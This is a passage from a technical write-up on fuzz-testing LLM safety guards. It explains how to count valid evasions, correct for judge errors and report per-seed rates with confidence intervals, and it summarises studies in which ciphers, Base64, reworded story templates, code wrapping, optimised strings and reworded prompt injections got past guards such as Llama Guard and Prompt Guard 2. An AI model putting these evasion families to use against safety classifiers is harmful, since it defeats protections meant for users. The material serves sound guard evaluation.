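Only the similarity check measures meaning. The grammar and perplexity checks suit tests of fluent rewording, but they would probably reject much of what a character-level fuzzer produces, including valid attacks that any reader could understand despite the misspellings.

After five 20-minute runs, the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.85 and required each mutant to differ at least moderately in wording from its seed and from that seed's other mutants. This left mutants of 87 seeds. A stricter wording rule would have left only 205 mutants, from 48 seeds, so requiring more variety can remove whole seeds from a test unnoticed.

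For two of the three subject areas, they also dropped 13 mutants that WildGuard, an openly available guard, did not classify as harmful. This is reasonable when testing a chat model, but it would be circular when testing a guard, because filtering with a second guard that has similar weaknesses would remove the evasions the tester was looking for.

Reviewers read a sample of 150 surviving mutants and judged that 134 of them (89%) kept the seed's harmful intent. Among the 312 mutants that a model had apparently answered after refusing the seed, only 88 (28%) clearly kept it. Another 159 had lost it, and the reviewers found the rest unclear or could not agree on them. They then read the models' answers to the 88 and to 47 of the unclear cases. Only 19 answers genuinely complied, all of them to mutants among the 88.

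The drop from 89% to 28% is to be expected if models answer harmless questions more readily than harmful ones. The same thing happens with a guard. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 mutants are still attacks, and the guard passes 2% of the attacks and 60% of the harmless mutants. Then 180 attacks and 600 harmless texts get through, so only 23% of the apparent evasions are valid, even though the operators preserved intent 90% of the time. A tester therefore has to check the evasions themselves, because the validity rate in a random sample of mutants can be much higher.

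Some of the confirmed cases are also debatable. In the example Moshood and colleagues use to introduce their method, the seed asks for insults that the user could direct at one group. The mutant names another group and asks which insults will be used, rather than which ones the user could use. The model listed some and suggested that they might help with education or content moderation. Some readers will see the mutant as the same request about a different group, and others as a question about abuse. The researchers agreed only moderately on the flagged cases (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.557, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

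Because LEST tested chat models, not a separate guard, the 19 cases are not direct evidence of how often a guard fails. The researchers read only the cases that a majority of three automatic judges had flagged, so they would have missed any compliance that the judges overlooked.

### How a judge's mistakes inflate the count

A judge with a modest error rate can badly distort the number of valid evasions. *SARSteer* (2025) compares a judge's labels with human labels on 500 answers. People labeled 314 of the answers safe, and the judge labeled 43 of those unsafe, a false-positive rate of 13.7%. It correctly flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe answers, or 98.4%. In all 43 false positives, the model had refused and then discussed the subject harmlessly.

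If a judge of mutants with the same error rates checked the 780 apparent evasions above, it would accept 177 of the 180 real attacks and 82 of the 600 harmless texts. The tester would then report 259 valid evasions, 44% more than the true 180.

Suppose the developers improve the guard so that it passes only 0.5% of the attacks but still passes 60% of the harmless mutants. Real evasions fall by 75%, from 180 to 45. The judge accepts 44 of them and the same 82 harmless texts, so the reported number falls by only 51%, from 259 to 126. The judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the reported failures as the guard improves.

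If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can correct for them. Let *N* be the number of apparent evasions, *A* the number the judge accepts, *r* the share of real attacks it accepts and *f* the share of harmless texts it accepts. The estimated number of valid evasions is

$$V = \frac{A - fN}{r - f}$$

For the original guard, this gives (259 − 0.137 × 780) / (0.984 − 0.137), or about 180. The rates have to come from human labels on mutants that passed this guard, because a judge may do much worse on those mutants than on the examples in its published test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision (the share of accepted cases that are real). In one of its comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the correction.

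Repeated attempts make the problem worse when the tester counts seeds instead of mutants. If five harmless mutants of one seed pass the guard and the judge's errors are independent, the judge has a 52% chance of accepting at least one. With 25, the chance is over 97%, so a loop that stops at the first accepted mutant would record a successful evasion for nearly every such seed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several accepted cases for each request instead of stopping at the first. A person can then read them.

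### Injections that pass the guard and still work

Biswas tested two real guards, the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's ProtectAI-v2 detector, and then ran the altered attacks against a model. A language model reworded 91 injections to read like ordinary document text, and for each guard Biswas kept the version of each injection with the lowest score. Prompt Guard 2 then missed 98.9% of the injections and ProtectAI-v2 missed 86.8%.

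Far fewer of the reworded injections still worked. Biswas gave them to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with no other protection, and checked whether it followed them. A program checked some kinds of injection by looking for a clear sign of success, such as an answer in the wrong language, and a judge model decided the rest. Of 91 injections, 14 got a confident pass from Prompt Guard 2 and also succeeded (15.4%, 95% interval 8.8% to 23.1%). For ProtectAI-v2, 15 did (16.5%, 95% interval 8.8% to 24.2%).

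The word "confidently" adds less than it seems to, because Biswas set the thresholds so low (0.004 for Prompt Guard 2 and 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2) that any text either guard passed had a score close to zero.

Prompt Guard 2 had already missed 59.3% of the injections before anyone reworded them, and ProtectAI-v2 had missed 64.8%, which leaves only 37 and 32 caught seeds, respectively. The published totals don't show how many of the 14 and 15 working injections came from caught seeds, so the rate of valid evasions among those seeds could be anywhere from zero to 38% for Prompt Guard 2 and from zero to 47% for ProtectAI-v2.

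Rewording also made the injections less likely to work on the model. Of the 91 injections, 35 worked originally, compared with 14 of the reworded versions chosen for Prompt Guard 2 and 18 of those chosen for ProtectAI-v2. In a larger set of 210 unaltered injections, tested on the same model, 23% got past Prompt Guard 2 and worked, and 29% got past ProtectAI-v2 and worked. Both rates are higher than those after rewording, although the sets differ and the intervals overlap. An attacker who reworded everything might well end up with fewer working attacks than one who changed nothing, even though rewording sharply raised the guards' miss rates.

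The injections that stopped working may still be harmful. A 3-billion-parameter model may ignore a softly worded instruction that a more capable model would follow, and a person might still recognise the instruction as an attack. Biswas's figures are based on the strictest of the three standards and a single small target model, so they can't show how many of these injections the guards were right to pass.

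## Which families of attack the loop reaches

A mutation loop can only find the weaknesses its operators test for. ContinuousFuzzer's built-in operators mostly change individual characters, and LEST's change words and grammar. A guard could do well against both sets of operators and still let through every request written in a cipher.

An attack family is a group of attacks that disguise harmful intent in the same general way. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks into thirteen families, while *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides them into ten strategies. The eight families in this table differ in what changes, which largely determines the kind of operator a tester needs.

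| Family | What changes | What can make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Characters inside words | A fixed rule |
| Encoding | The whole text, which goes into a cipher or code | A fixed rule |
| Wording | Words and sentences, from synonyms to hints and euphemisms | A word list for synonyms, a language model for paraphrases, a person for reliable hints |
| Framing story | The setting around the request, such as a role or a film script | A fixed rule for a stored template, a person or language model for a new one |
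| Code wrapping | The request becomes data inside a computer program | A fixed rule with a stored template |
| Optimised strings | A search program attaches a string, often a meaningless one | A search that uses the guard's scores or internal calculations |
| Language | The language of the request | A translation program or language model |
| Several turns | The request spreads over several messages | A person or language model that can hold a conversation |

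Fixed rules reach more of these families than one might expect. A short program can encode a text or paste it into a stored story without understanding it. But it can only use the stories in its library, which someone had to write. The families also overlap. One code wrapper that Bassani and Sanchez tested scrambles the request and supplies a function to unscramble it, so it could equally count as encoding.

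Rewording attacks is harder to automate. Bassani and Sanchez wrote their indirect phrasings by hand because the automatic methods they knew of often changed the meaning. Even a rewording that keeps the meaning may not help an attacker. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a language model repeatedly swapped in synonyms so that jailbreaks would no longer resemble the guard's stored examples. More of them got past the component that compares prompts with those examples, but the guard as a whole detected them at least as well as before. A tester should therefore submit mutants to the complete guard.

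Attacks over several turns don't fit a loop that alters one text at a time. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes conversations that escalate through requests that each look innocuous. If a tester alters the second message, the model may reply differently and the stored third message may no longer make sense, so the tester has to hold the conversation again. The paper also cites a collection of 537 human-written conversations that exploit the flow of a conversation in ways that automated single-message attacks don't reproduce. A guard that examines each message separately, as Model Armor does, may find nothing unsafe in any of them.

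### One hundred unsafe prompts in disguise

Bassani and Sanchez covered six of the eight families, leaving out changes of language and attacks spread over several turns. They tested 13 guards and two versions of Mistral 7B, a general language model that they told to act as a guard. They applied every alteration to each of 100 plainly unsafe English seed prompts.

The table gives the results for Llama Guard 3 8B. In the last column, a prompt counts as missed if at least one altered version got past the classifier.

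| Alteration | Versions of each prompt | Misses per 100, single version | Misses per 100, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Typos in keywords | 5 | 6 to 13 | 20 |
| Disguised keywords | 6 | 2 to 22 | 32 |
| Indirect phrasing | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Ciphers | 3 | 71 to 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreak templates | 84 | 10 on average | 100 |
| A known story template | 5 | 1 to 15 | 15 |
| The same template, reworded | 5 | 50 to 65 | 68 |
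| Code wrapping | 8 | 16 to 81 | 87 |
| Optimised strings | 3 | 54 to 100 | 100 |

(The text of the paper gives 30 for disguised keywords. The paper's own table has 32, and 30 is its figure for another version of Llama Guard in the next column.)

The last column is a poor guide to which family is most dangerous, because the number of attempts varies widely between families. A single template got past the guard for only about 10 prompts in 100, but with 84 templates, every prompt had at least one that worked. Indirect phrasing had only one attempt per prompt, yet it did as well as the best of six ways to disguise keywords. Someone who could write several hints for each request would probably do better. Indirect phrasing therefore looks like the more serious weakness, and simple operators can't produce it.

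The result for optimised strings also depends on what the attacker knows. Bassani and Sanchez used the guards' internal weights to search for strings that fooled each guard. Adding one token (a word or part of a word) was enough for 54 of the 100 prompts, and four tokens were enough for all of them. A customer who sees only "allowed" or "blocked" can't run the same search.

Every guard was available by February 2025, none was a commercial service, and most had no more than about 10 billion parameters. Bassani and Sanchez also warn that their prompts are blunt, so a guard that did well on them might do worse on subtler ones. They say most language models can understand text altered in these ways, but they don't report checking that the mutants still made sense, so the evasion counts may include some that didn't.

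Nearly every miss in the table comes from a caught seed, but that isn't true of every guard in the study. Google's Shield Gemma 9B missed 28 unaltered prompts and 48 with the most effective typo, so as few as 20 of those 48 misses may have come from the 72 seeds it originally caught.

### Safe prompts and a reworded story

IBM's Granite Guardian 3 2B missed none of the unsafe prompts with typos or disguised keywords, so a loop that submitted only attacks would find no failures. Bassani and Sanchez also altered 100 safe prompts in the same ways. Granite Guardian flagged 3 of them unaltered, between 40 and 62 with typos, and 99 when look-alike characters replaced letters in the keywords. It was blocking disguised prompts largely regardless of their content. Blocking look-alike characters may do little harm, because few people disguise an innocent request, but many people make typos in one.

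Neither version of Granite Guardian 3 distinguished harmful Morse code from harmless Morse code. The 2B version flagged all 100 unsafe prompts and all 100 safe ones, while the larger 8B version flagged none of the 200. A loop without safe prompts would put the 2B version's miss rate at 0% and the 8B version's at 100%. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged more safe prompts (48) than unsafe ones (29) when the text was written as character numbers.

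The second control tested whether guards had learned a particular published attack, a template that nests scenes inside a story. Granite Guardian 3 2B caught every unsafe prompt in all five of the template's settings, but it also flagged every safe prompt. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template while keeping its logic, the guard missed between 55 and 98 unsafe prompts, depending on the setting. The researchers suspect the guard had seen the original template, or something similar, in training.

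Shield Gemma 9B would have passed the first control. It did about as well with the known template as without it and flagged none of the safe prompts inside the template. Its misses rose from between 22 and 32 to between 73 and 80 after the template was reworded. Bassani and Sanchez's explanation is less convincing here, because the new wording worked better against all 15 models and may be a better disguise. Either way, the result for a stored template was a poor predictor of the result for the next one.

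A mutation loop can adopt both controls with little extra work. The tester runs harmless texts through the same operators and withholds some newly written templates from the developers. Some later evaluations still lack the first control. *BabelSafe* (2026), which tests 11 multilingual guards, scores attack-altered prompts only by whether the guard flags them, so a guard that flagged every altered prompt would get a perfect score. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that guards were less accurate on novel prompts and suggests that they may have overfitted to public benchmarks. Accuracy fell least for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, by 6.3%.

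### Newer guards

Encoding still defeats guards released since Bassani and Sanchez's study. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards, including Meta's Llama Guard 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, on prompts, on models' written reasoning and on their final answers. Of the ten attack strategies, encoding did the most damage at all three stages. PolyGuard 8B, the best guard on prompts overall, had an F1 score of about 83 out of 100 for judging reasoning. When the prompt had been in code, the score was 15. (The corresponding figures for prompts alone appear only in a chart.)

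*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) illustrates how narrowly a guard can learn a cipher. Its developers trained a small guard on text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, then tested it on a version of the same cipher that treated six Russian letters differently. The guard missed 67.5% of the harmful requests. After the developers made the two versions match and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%, but they didn't measure the effect of each change separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. The guard also wrongly flagged 13.9% of altered harmless requests in its Russian test, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones. Over several rounds of training, reducing one kind of error repeatedly increased the other.

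Changing the language matters less for strong models, at least when the new language is Chinese. Li and colleagues compared eight systems, including GPT-6 Astra acting as a judge, Llama Guard 3, and Jev, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities instead of text. Translation into Chinese got between 8% and 14% of previously blocked requests past the six systems they tested it on. Part of that is noise, since the five general models changed their verdicts on 4.0% to 8.6% of unaltered inputs when asked again. Wu and colleagues found that 17 of their 18 guards scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones, the exception being Llama Guard 4, which scored 57 on Chinese and 69 on English. Their Chinese and English prompts were separate samples, however, so the comparison doesn't show what translating a given prompt would do. Neither result is strong evidence about languages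 with less training data.

Framing produced the widest gap between the systems that Li and colleagues compared. When they added a sentence asking only for a general explanation of why someone might make the harmful request, GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the messages it had previously blocked, and Jev passed 9%. They point out that passing such a message may be correct, because explaining a motive does little harm. With three similar framings, no system passed more than 8% of the messages it had blocked, so a tester who had chosen one of those would have reported almost no weakness to framing.

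Optimised strings look much weaker when the attacker hasn't aimed them at the guard. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a version of Llama Guard let through 3% of prompts containing strings from the search method Bassani and Sanchez used. The results probably differ because Bassani and Sanchez searched against each guard directly, whereas attackers normally use the method against the chat model. The same guard let through 21% of prompts from AutoDAN, a program that evolves readable jailbreaks.

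All three guards in *HE-Guardrail* let through at least 98.5% of the conversations from a multi-turn attack. However, only about 16% of those attacks succeeded, with or without Llama Guard, so most of the conversations it let through did no harm. A guard that is better at classifying whole conversations may do far better. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports the AUROC of guards on conversations written by people. AUROC is the chance that a guard scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and the small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695.

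Some changes that matter fall outside all eight families, such as adding harmless background passages to a harmful query. When She et al. tested this, Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict in 24% of cases, more than any other guard they tested. About 90% of those changes were for the worse.

### Uneven results within one guard

The differences between families are just as large when the guard and the requests stay the same. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard on 100 unsafe prompts and three altered versions of each. The guard caught 72 of the plain prompts, 50 in a role-play template, 20 in a code wrapper and 12 in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

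Those totals limit how often each mutation could have worked on the caught seeds, though they don't show which prompts the guard caught each time. Even if all 12 of the Base64 prompts it caught were among the 72 it had caught in plain form, the other 60 got through, so Base64 worked on at least 83% of the caught seeds. The template worked on between 31% and 69%. The guard missed 28 plain prompts, while a related guard missed one in Bassani and Sanchez's study, probably because their prompts were blunter. An attack family's success rate therefore depends on the seeds as well as the guard.

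Yang and colleagues retrained guards on ten kinds of attack, one prompt at a time. Their own guard, AdaptiveGuard, reached its best result on templates after two prompts, while Llama Guard needed four to six. Base64 and translation into Zulu took longest. A stored template has nearly the same words every time, so a guard can quickly learn to recognise it, but it may also learn to block anything inside the template. The 954 ordinary prompts that Yang and colleagues used to check for damage can't reveal this problem, but harmless requests inside the same templates could.

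*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) reports even more extreme results for the small guard it introduces. At its default threshold of 0.25, the guard caught all 60 prompts with noisy strings attached and all 100 in Base64, but none of the 60 that hid the request inside a harmless-looking structure such as a research scenario. The Base64 result depends on a step that decodes the text first, and the guard caught 7% of the Base64 prompts without it.

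The paper reports that lowering the threshold to 0.03 catches all 60 structured prompts without blocking any of 2,000 harmless ones, but its other figures contradict this. Most structured prompts score between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them. The guard's precision at the default threshold also implies that it already blocks roughly one harmless prompt in twenty. The claim needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

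### Families that supply no seeds

If Reflex-Guard really catches none of the structured prompts, a loop that starts from caught attacks will never mutate those prompts. It will mutate only noisy strings and Base64, where the guard did perfectly, so the resulting evasion rate will cover only the guard's strongest families.

How serious this is depends on where the seeds come from. If they come from a public collection of attacks, the tester at least sees the 60 seeds that the guard missed and can report them. Some companies may prefer to draw seeds from their own records of blocked messages, which are more realistic, but those records omit any family of attacks that the guard always misses.

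Li and colleagues also calculate their rates only from inputs that a system caught unaltered, which can leave out many of the attacks that get through. Llama Guard 3 flagged 52 of 100 phishing emails, and adding one sentence about the email's purpose got 62% of those 52, or about 32 emails, past it. If it still missed the other 48, about 80 of the 100 would get through. The smallest guard in their study, a 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, flagged only 11 of 100 prompt injections, so a mutation loop would have just 11 seeds for the whole family.

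### A coverage grid

A tester can show these gaps by putting the results in a grid, with a row for each family of seeds and a column for each family of operators. This invented example has 20 seeds per row. Each cell gives the number of caught seeds for which the operator produced at least one valid evasion.

| Seed family | Caught unaltered | Misspelling | Paraphrase | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
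| Plain requests | 19 of 20 | 2 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| Story templates | 12 of 20 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Code wrapping | 0 of 20 | no seeds | no seeds | no seeds |
| Several turns | 6 of 20 | not run | not run | not run |

Half of the twelve cells are empty. The guard caught no code-wrapped seeds, so there was nothing to mutate. It caught six conversations, but the tester's operators accept only single messages, so it couldn't mutate them. An empty cell doesn't mean zero evasions. Reporting a 0 for code wrapping would be badly wrong, because all 20 original attacks got through.

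Adding up the filled cells gives 17 successes in 93 combinations of seed and operator, or 18%. Suppose the developers improve the guard so that it also catches 10 of the code-wrapped seeds, and nothing else changes. If operators defeat these new catches in 20 of 30 combinations, the total becomes 37 out of 123, or 30%. The evasion rate has gone up by more than half even though the guard blocks ten more attacks than before. Comparing the two versions row by row avoids mistaking this improvement for a decline.

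The tester can also fill some of the gaps by turning a seed family into an operator. None of the caught seeds used code wrapping, but a rule can put each of the 19 caught plain requests into a code wrapper and submit it again. Bassani and Sanchez essentially did this for all six of their families, so their results for Llama Guard 3 8B have no empty rows. The method works for any family that a fixed rule or a language model can produce from a plain request. Attacks that span several turns require an operator that can carry on a conversation with the protected model, and a guard that receives more than the latest message.

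## From counts to an evasion rate

Each cell of a coverage grid counts caught seeds that have at least one valid evasion. Counting mutants instead would give a much lower percentage for the same run. A reader can't tell from a bare "3%" or "15%" whether the tester counted seeds or mutants.

### Rates per mutant and per seed

The evasion rate per mutant is the share of tested mutants that are evasions. The evasion rate per seed is the share of caught seeds with at least one evasion within a stated number of tries. Suppose a tester has 1,000 seeds and makes 20 mutants of each one that the guard catches.

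| Count | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 1,000 | |
| Caught seeds | 900 | 90% of seeds (the recall) |
| Mutants tested | 18,000 | |
| Evasions | 540 | 3% of mutants |
| Caught seeds with an evasion | 180 | 20% of caught seeds |
| Caught seeds with a valid evasion | 135 | 15% of caught seeds |

The 3% applies to someone who alters a blocked attack once, at random, and sends it again. The 20% applies to someone who tries 20 versions and needs only one to pass. Most attackers can retry, so the rate per seed is usually the better figure to report first. It should count only valid evasions, which makes it 15% here.

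The rate per mutant also depends on when the loop stops. If each of the 180 seeds had exactly three evasions among its 20 mutants, a loop that moved on to the next seed after each first evasion would have tested about 15,300 mutants and recorded 180 evasions, or 1.2%. The rate per seed would still be 20%. A rate per mutant is therefore hard to compare between tools unless they all use the full budget.

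### Adding the seeds that the guard missed

Neither rate includes the 100 seeds that the guard let through unaltered. If *r* is the guard's recall on the seeds and *e* is the valid evasion rate per seed, the share of all seeds that get through in some form is

$$M = (1 - r) + r e$$

In the example, this is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 23.5%. Of the 1,000 attacks, 100 passed as written and another 135 passed after alteration.

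Leaving out the seed misses can rank two guards in the wrong order. Suppose a second guard catches only 600 of the 1,000 seeds, and 5% of those 600 have a valid evasion. Its evasion rate is a third of the first guard's, but including the 400 seeds it missed brings its total to 43%. Its evasion rate may be low because it catches only the most blatant attacks, which are also the hardest to disguise.

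Both numbers in the formula have to come from the same seeds. A tester can't use a vendor's published recall of 97%, measured on the vendor's own collection, to work out how many of the tester's seeds the guard would miss.

### How the rate grows with tries

If every mutant had an independent 3% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one evasion in *k* tries would be 1 − 0.97^*k*. After 20 tries that comes to 46%, more than twice the 20% in the example.

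| Mutants per seed | Seeds with an evasion, if mutants were independent | Seeds with an evasion, in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 12% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 20 | 46% | 20% |

The tester can work out the last column without running anything again. If *c* of a seed's *n* mutants are evasions, the chance that a random choice of *k* of them includes at least one is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

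and the average over all caught seeds gives the rate for *k* tries.

The gap arises because mutants of one seed share a topic, most of their words, and a starting score. If the guard's threshold is 0.5, almost any edit might get a seed that scores 0.52 past the guard, while 20 edits might all fail on a seed that scores 0.99. The evasions therefore come mostly from a few seeds that scored just above the threshold.

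Real results show the same pattern. In Bassani and Sanchez's typo test, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 11, 6, 13, 9 and 8 of 100 prompts with five kinds of typo. If those misses were independent, about 39 prompts would get through with at least one kind. The measured number was 20, out of a possible range from 13, if the same prompts failed every time, to 47, if no prompt failed twice. For Shield Gemma 9B, the same calculation gives 92, but the measured number was 48, partly because most of the 28 prompts it missed unaltered probably got through in every version.

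The results for jailbreak templates were different. Llama Guard 3 8B missed an average of 10 prompts in 100 per template, and all 100 got past it with at least one of the 84 templates. But nearly all would get through after 84 tries even if the misses were independent, so this result can't show whether they overlapped. The result for one of the two versions of Mistral 7B that Bassani and Sanchez used as guards is more informative. It missed about 3 prompts in 100 per template, for which the formula gives roughly 92% after 84 tries, but all 100 got through. A few templates that work on almost every request would explain this. Even one template that always worked would raise the total to 100% while adding only about one percentage point to the average.

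The per-seed evasion rate grows more slowly than independence predicts when the classifier's weakness lies in a few seeds, and it can grow faster when the weakness lies in a few operators. Raising the per-mutant rate to a power is therefore not a safe way to estimate the per-seed rate in either case.

The tester has measured the rate only for 20 tries, so predicting it for more requires an assumption about the seeds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful query its own probability of success and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The method fits the curve to a small number of attempts per query and calculates the rate for a larger number. A beta distribution that matches the example's 3% and 20% predicts that about 32% of caught seeds would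 have an evasion within 100 tries. But the same two figures also fit a guard that only about 21% of the seeds can ever evade, and the rate would then level off at 21%.

### How precise the rate is

Another 1,000 seeds from the same source would give a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty with a method that, over many repeated samples, should include the true rate 95% of the time. For 135 of 900 seeds, the interval is 12.8% to 17.5%. This is the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate *p̂* among *n* seeds, with *z* = 1.96, is

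$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The familiar formula, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives almost the same answer here, 12.7% to 17.3%, but it is unreliable for small samples, such as a cell of the coverage grid. When a misspelling got 2 of 19 plain requests past the guard, the formula gives −3% to 24%, while the Wilson interval is 3% to 31%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results with known true rates and found that, with 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Python library SciPy has a function for the Wilson interval.

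These intervals assume that the observations are independent, which is reasonable for unrelated seeds but wrong for mutants, because the 20 mutants of one seed partly repeat the same information. Treating the 18,000 mutants as independent gives an interval of about 2.75% to 3.25% for the rate per mutant, and the correct interval is wider.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect in ordinary tests of language models. One of them, MGSM, has 250 math questions, each translated into several languages, so the translations of a question form a group, much like the mutants of a seed. The standard error, which determines the width of the interval, was 0.86 points when Miller ignored the groups and 1.62 points when he accounted for them. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

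*GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey research that explains the size of the effect. With *n̄* mutants per seed, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between mutants of the same seed. It is 0 if they succeed or fail independently, and 1 if a seed's mutants either all get through or all fail. In the example, with three evasions for each of 180 seeds, *ρ* is about 0.08 and the factor is about 2.5. The 18,000 tests are worth roughly 7,300 independent ones, and the interval becomes 2.6% to 3.4%. Doubling the mutants to 40 per seed would raise the effective number only to about 8,900, if *ρ* stayed the same. Doubling the seeds would raise it to about 14,600.

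The usual way to account for the grouping without a formula is to resample by seed. A program draws 900 seeds at random from the 900, allowing repeats, and takes all 20 mutants of each seed it draws. Drawing individual mutants instead would treat them as independent again. The program calculates the evasion rate, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, includes this procedure.

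Seeds can come in groups too. If a tester made the 1,000 seeds by putting different requests into 30 stored templates, the program should draw whole templates, and even the interval for 135 of 900 would be too narrow. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections for grouping tend to understate the error when there are fewer than about 50 groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that corrected intervals were still unreliable with little data.

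### A run with no evasions

Suppose none of the 900 caught seeds had produced an evasion. The familiar formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the tester had proved the guard perfect. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be and still produce this result reasonably often. If the true rate per seed is *p*, the chance of no evasions in 900 seeds is (1 − *p*)^900. That falls to 5% when *p* is 0.33%, so with 95% confidence the rate is below about 0.33%. (Software that calculates a two-sided exact interval will give 0.41%, because it leaves 2.5% on each side.)

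A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of seeds. Dividing by the 18,000 mutants instead would give 0.017%, which is far too optimistic for the reason above. With only 19 seeds, finding no evasions is compatible with an evasion rate of up to 15%.

The 0.33% applies only to seeds like these, altered 20 times by these operators.

### Comparing two versions of a guard

Suppose the tester changes the guard and reruns the same mutants. Both versions catch the same 900 seeds, but the number with a valid evasion falls from 135 (15%) to 108 (12%). If the tester treats the two runs as separate samples, the interval for the improvement runs from slightly below zero to 6 percentage points, so the change might have had no effect.

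Both runs use the same seeds, however, so they are not separate samples, and Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question, here each seed. Suppose 94 seeds have a valid evasion against both versions, 41 only against the old one and 14 only against the new one. The improvement is still 3 points, but its interval is now 1.4 to 4.6 points, which is good evidence that the new version is better on these seeds. If the versions catch different seeds, the tester should compare the share of all 1,000 seeds that get through, because comparing only the seeds that both caught would hide a change in recall.

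### Resubmitting the seeds unaltered

A guard may give different verdicts on the same text. Suppose it blocks a borderline attack 80% of the time. If a tester submits that attack 20 more times unchanged, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8^20, or 98.8%. A mutation loop that made 20 attempts would almost certainly record an evasion for this seed, even if its mutation operators changed nothing.

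Setting a model to always choose its most likely next token doesn't fully remove the variation. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that rerunning identical prompts under that setting changed 6.3% of responses. When two tokens are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences decide between them, and those differences depend on which other prompts the computer is processing at the time. The responses were long, and half of those that changed had matched for at least the first 448 characters, so a guard that writes a single word should vary less.

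Li and colleagues resubmitted each unaltered text twice. Llama Guard 3 changed no verdicts on the one task for which they report its result, and the commercial judge Jev changed 1.0% of its verdicts on one task and none on another. The general models they used as judges changed 4.0% to 8.6%. This control therefore matters most when the guard is a general model with instructions.

A steady overall score doesn't show that individual verdicts are steady. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a judge model that compares the answers of two chat models, without changing anything. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the total score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The study used two closely matched chat models, and the outcome never changed on prompts where one was plainly better, so 21.2% is probably high for other uses. In a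 mutation loop, the changes can't cancel out, because a single pass counts the seed as evaded even if 19 blocks follow.

As a control, the tester resubmits every caught seed unaltered, as many times as it has mutants. Suppose 18 of the 900 seeds pass at least once in 20 repeats, and 15 of them are among the 135 with a valid evasion. For those 15, the tester can't attribute the evasion to the alterations. The other 882 seeds were stable, and 120 of them (13.6%) have a valid evasion. Both figures belong in the results. An attacker can exploit an unstable verdict by resending the same attack, but training the guard on reworded attacks may not fix it.

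### Harmless texts altered in the same way

The tester should report two false-positive rates, one for ordinary harmless texts and one for harmless texts altered by the same operators. Suppose the guard in the example blocks 50 of 5,000 harmless messages (1%) unaltered and 150 (3%) after one alteration each. An ordinary user sends a message once, typos included, and doesn't try 20 versions to see whether one gets blocked, so one alteration per message is enough and the rate per mutant is the right measure.

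MD-Judge, another guard in the study by Bassani and Sanchez, had much the same problem with jailbreak templates as Granite Guardian had with typos. It caught all 100 unsafe prompts in each of the 84 templates, but it also flagged 89% of the safe prompts placed in them. Some of the templates may be objectionable even with a safe prompt inside. Unlike Granite Guardian, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged at most 2 of 100 safe prompts with any kind of typo.

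The false-positive rate on unaltered text matters even when two guards catch the same number of attacks. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, Jev and GPT-6 Astra each stopped 79% of 100 harmful requests, but Jev also stopped 27% of 100 harmless ones, compared with 15% for GPT-6 Astra. Among the 18 guards that Wu and colleagues tested, some blocked a lot of safe content and others missed a lot of unsafe content. The fairest comparison sets the guards' thresholds so that they all have the same false-positive rate before the loop starts.

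A hundred harmless texts are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to confirm a low false-positive rate. If the guard flags none of them, its true rate could still be 3%. Confirming a rate below 0.1%, the level at which large services may operate, takes about 3,000 harmless texts if none are flagged, and more if any are.

### Flip rate

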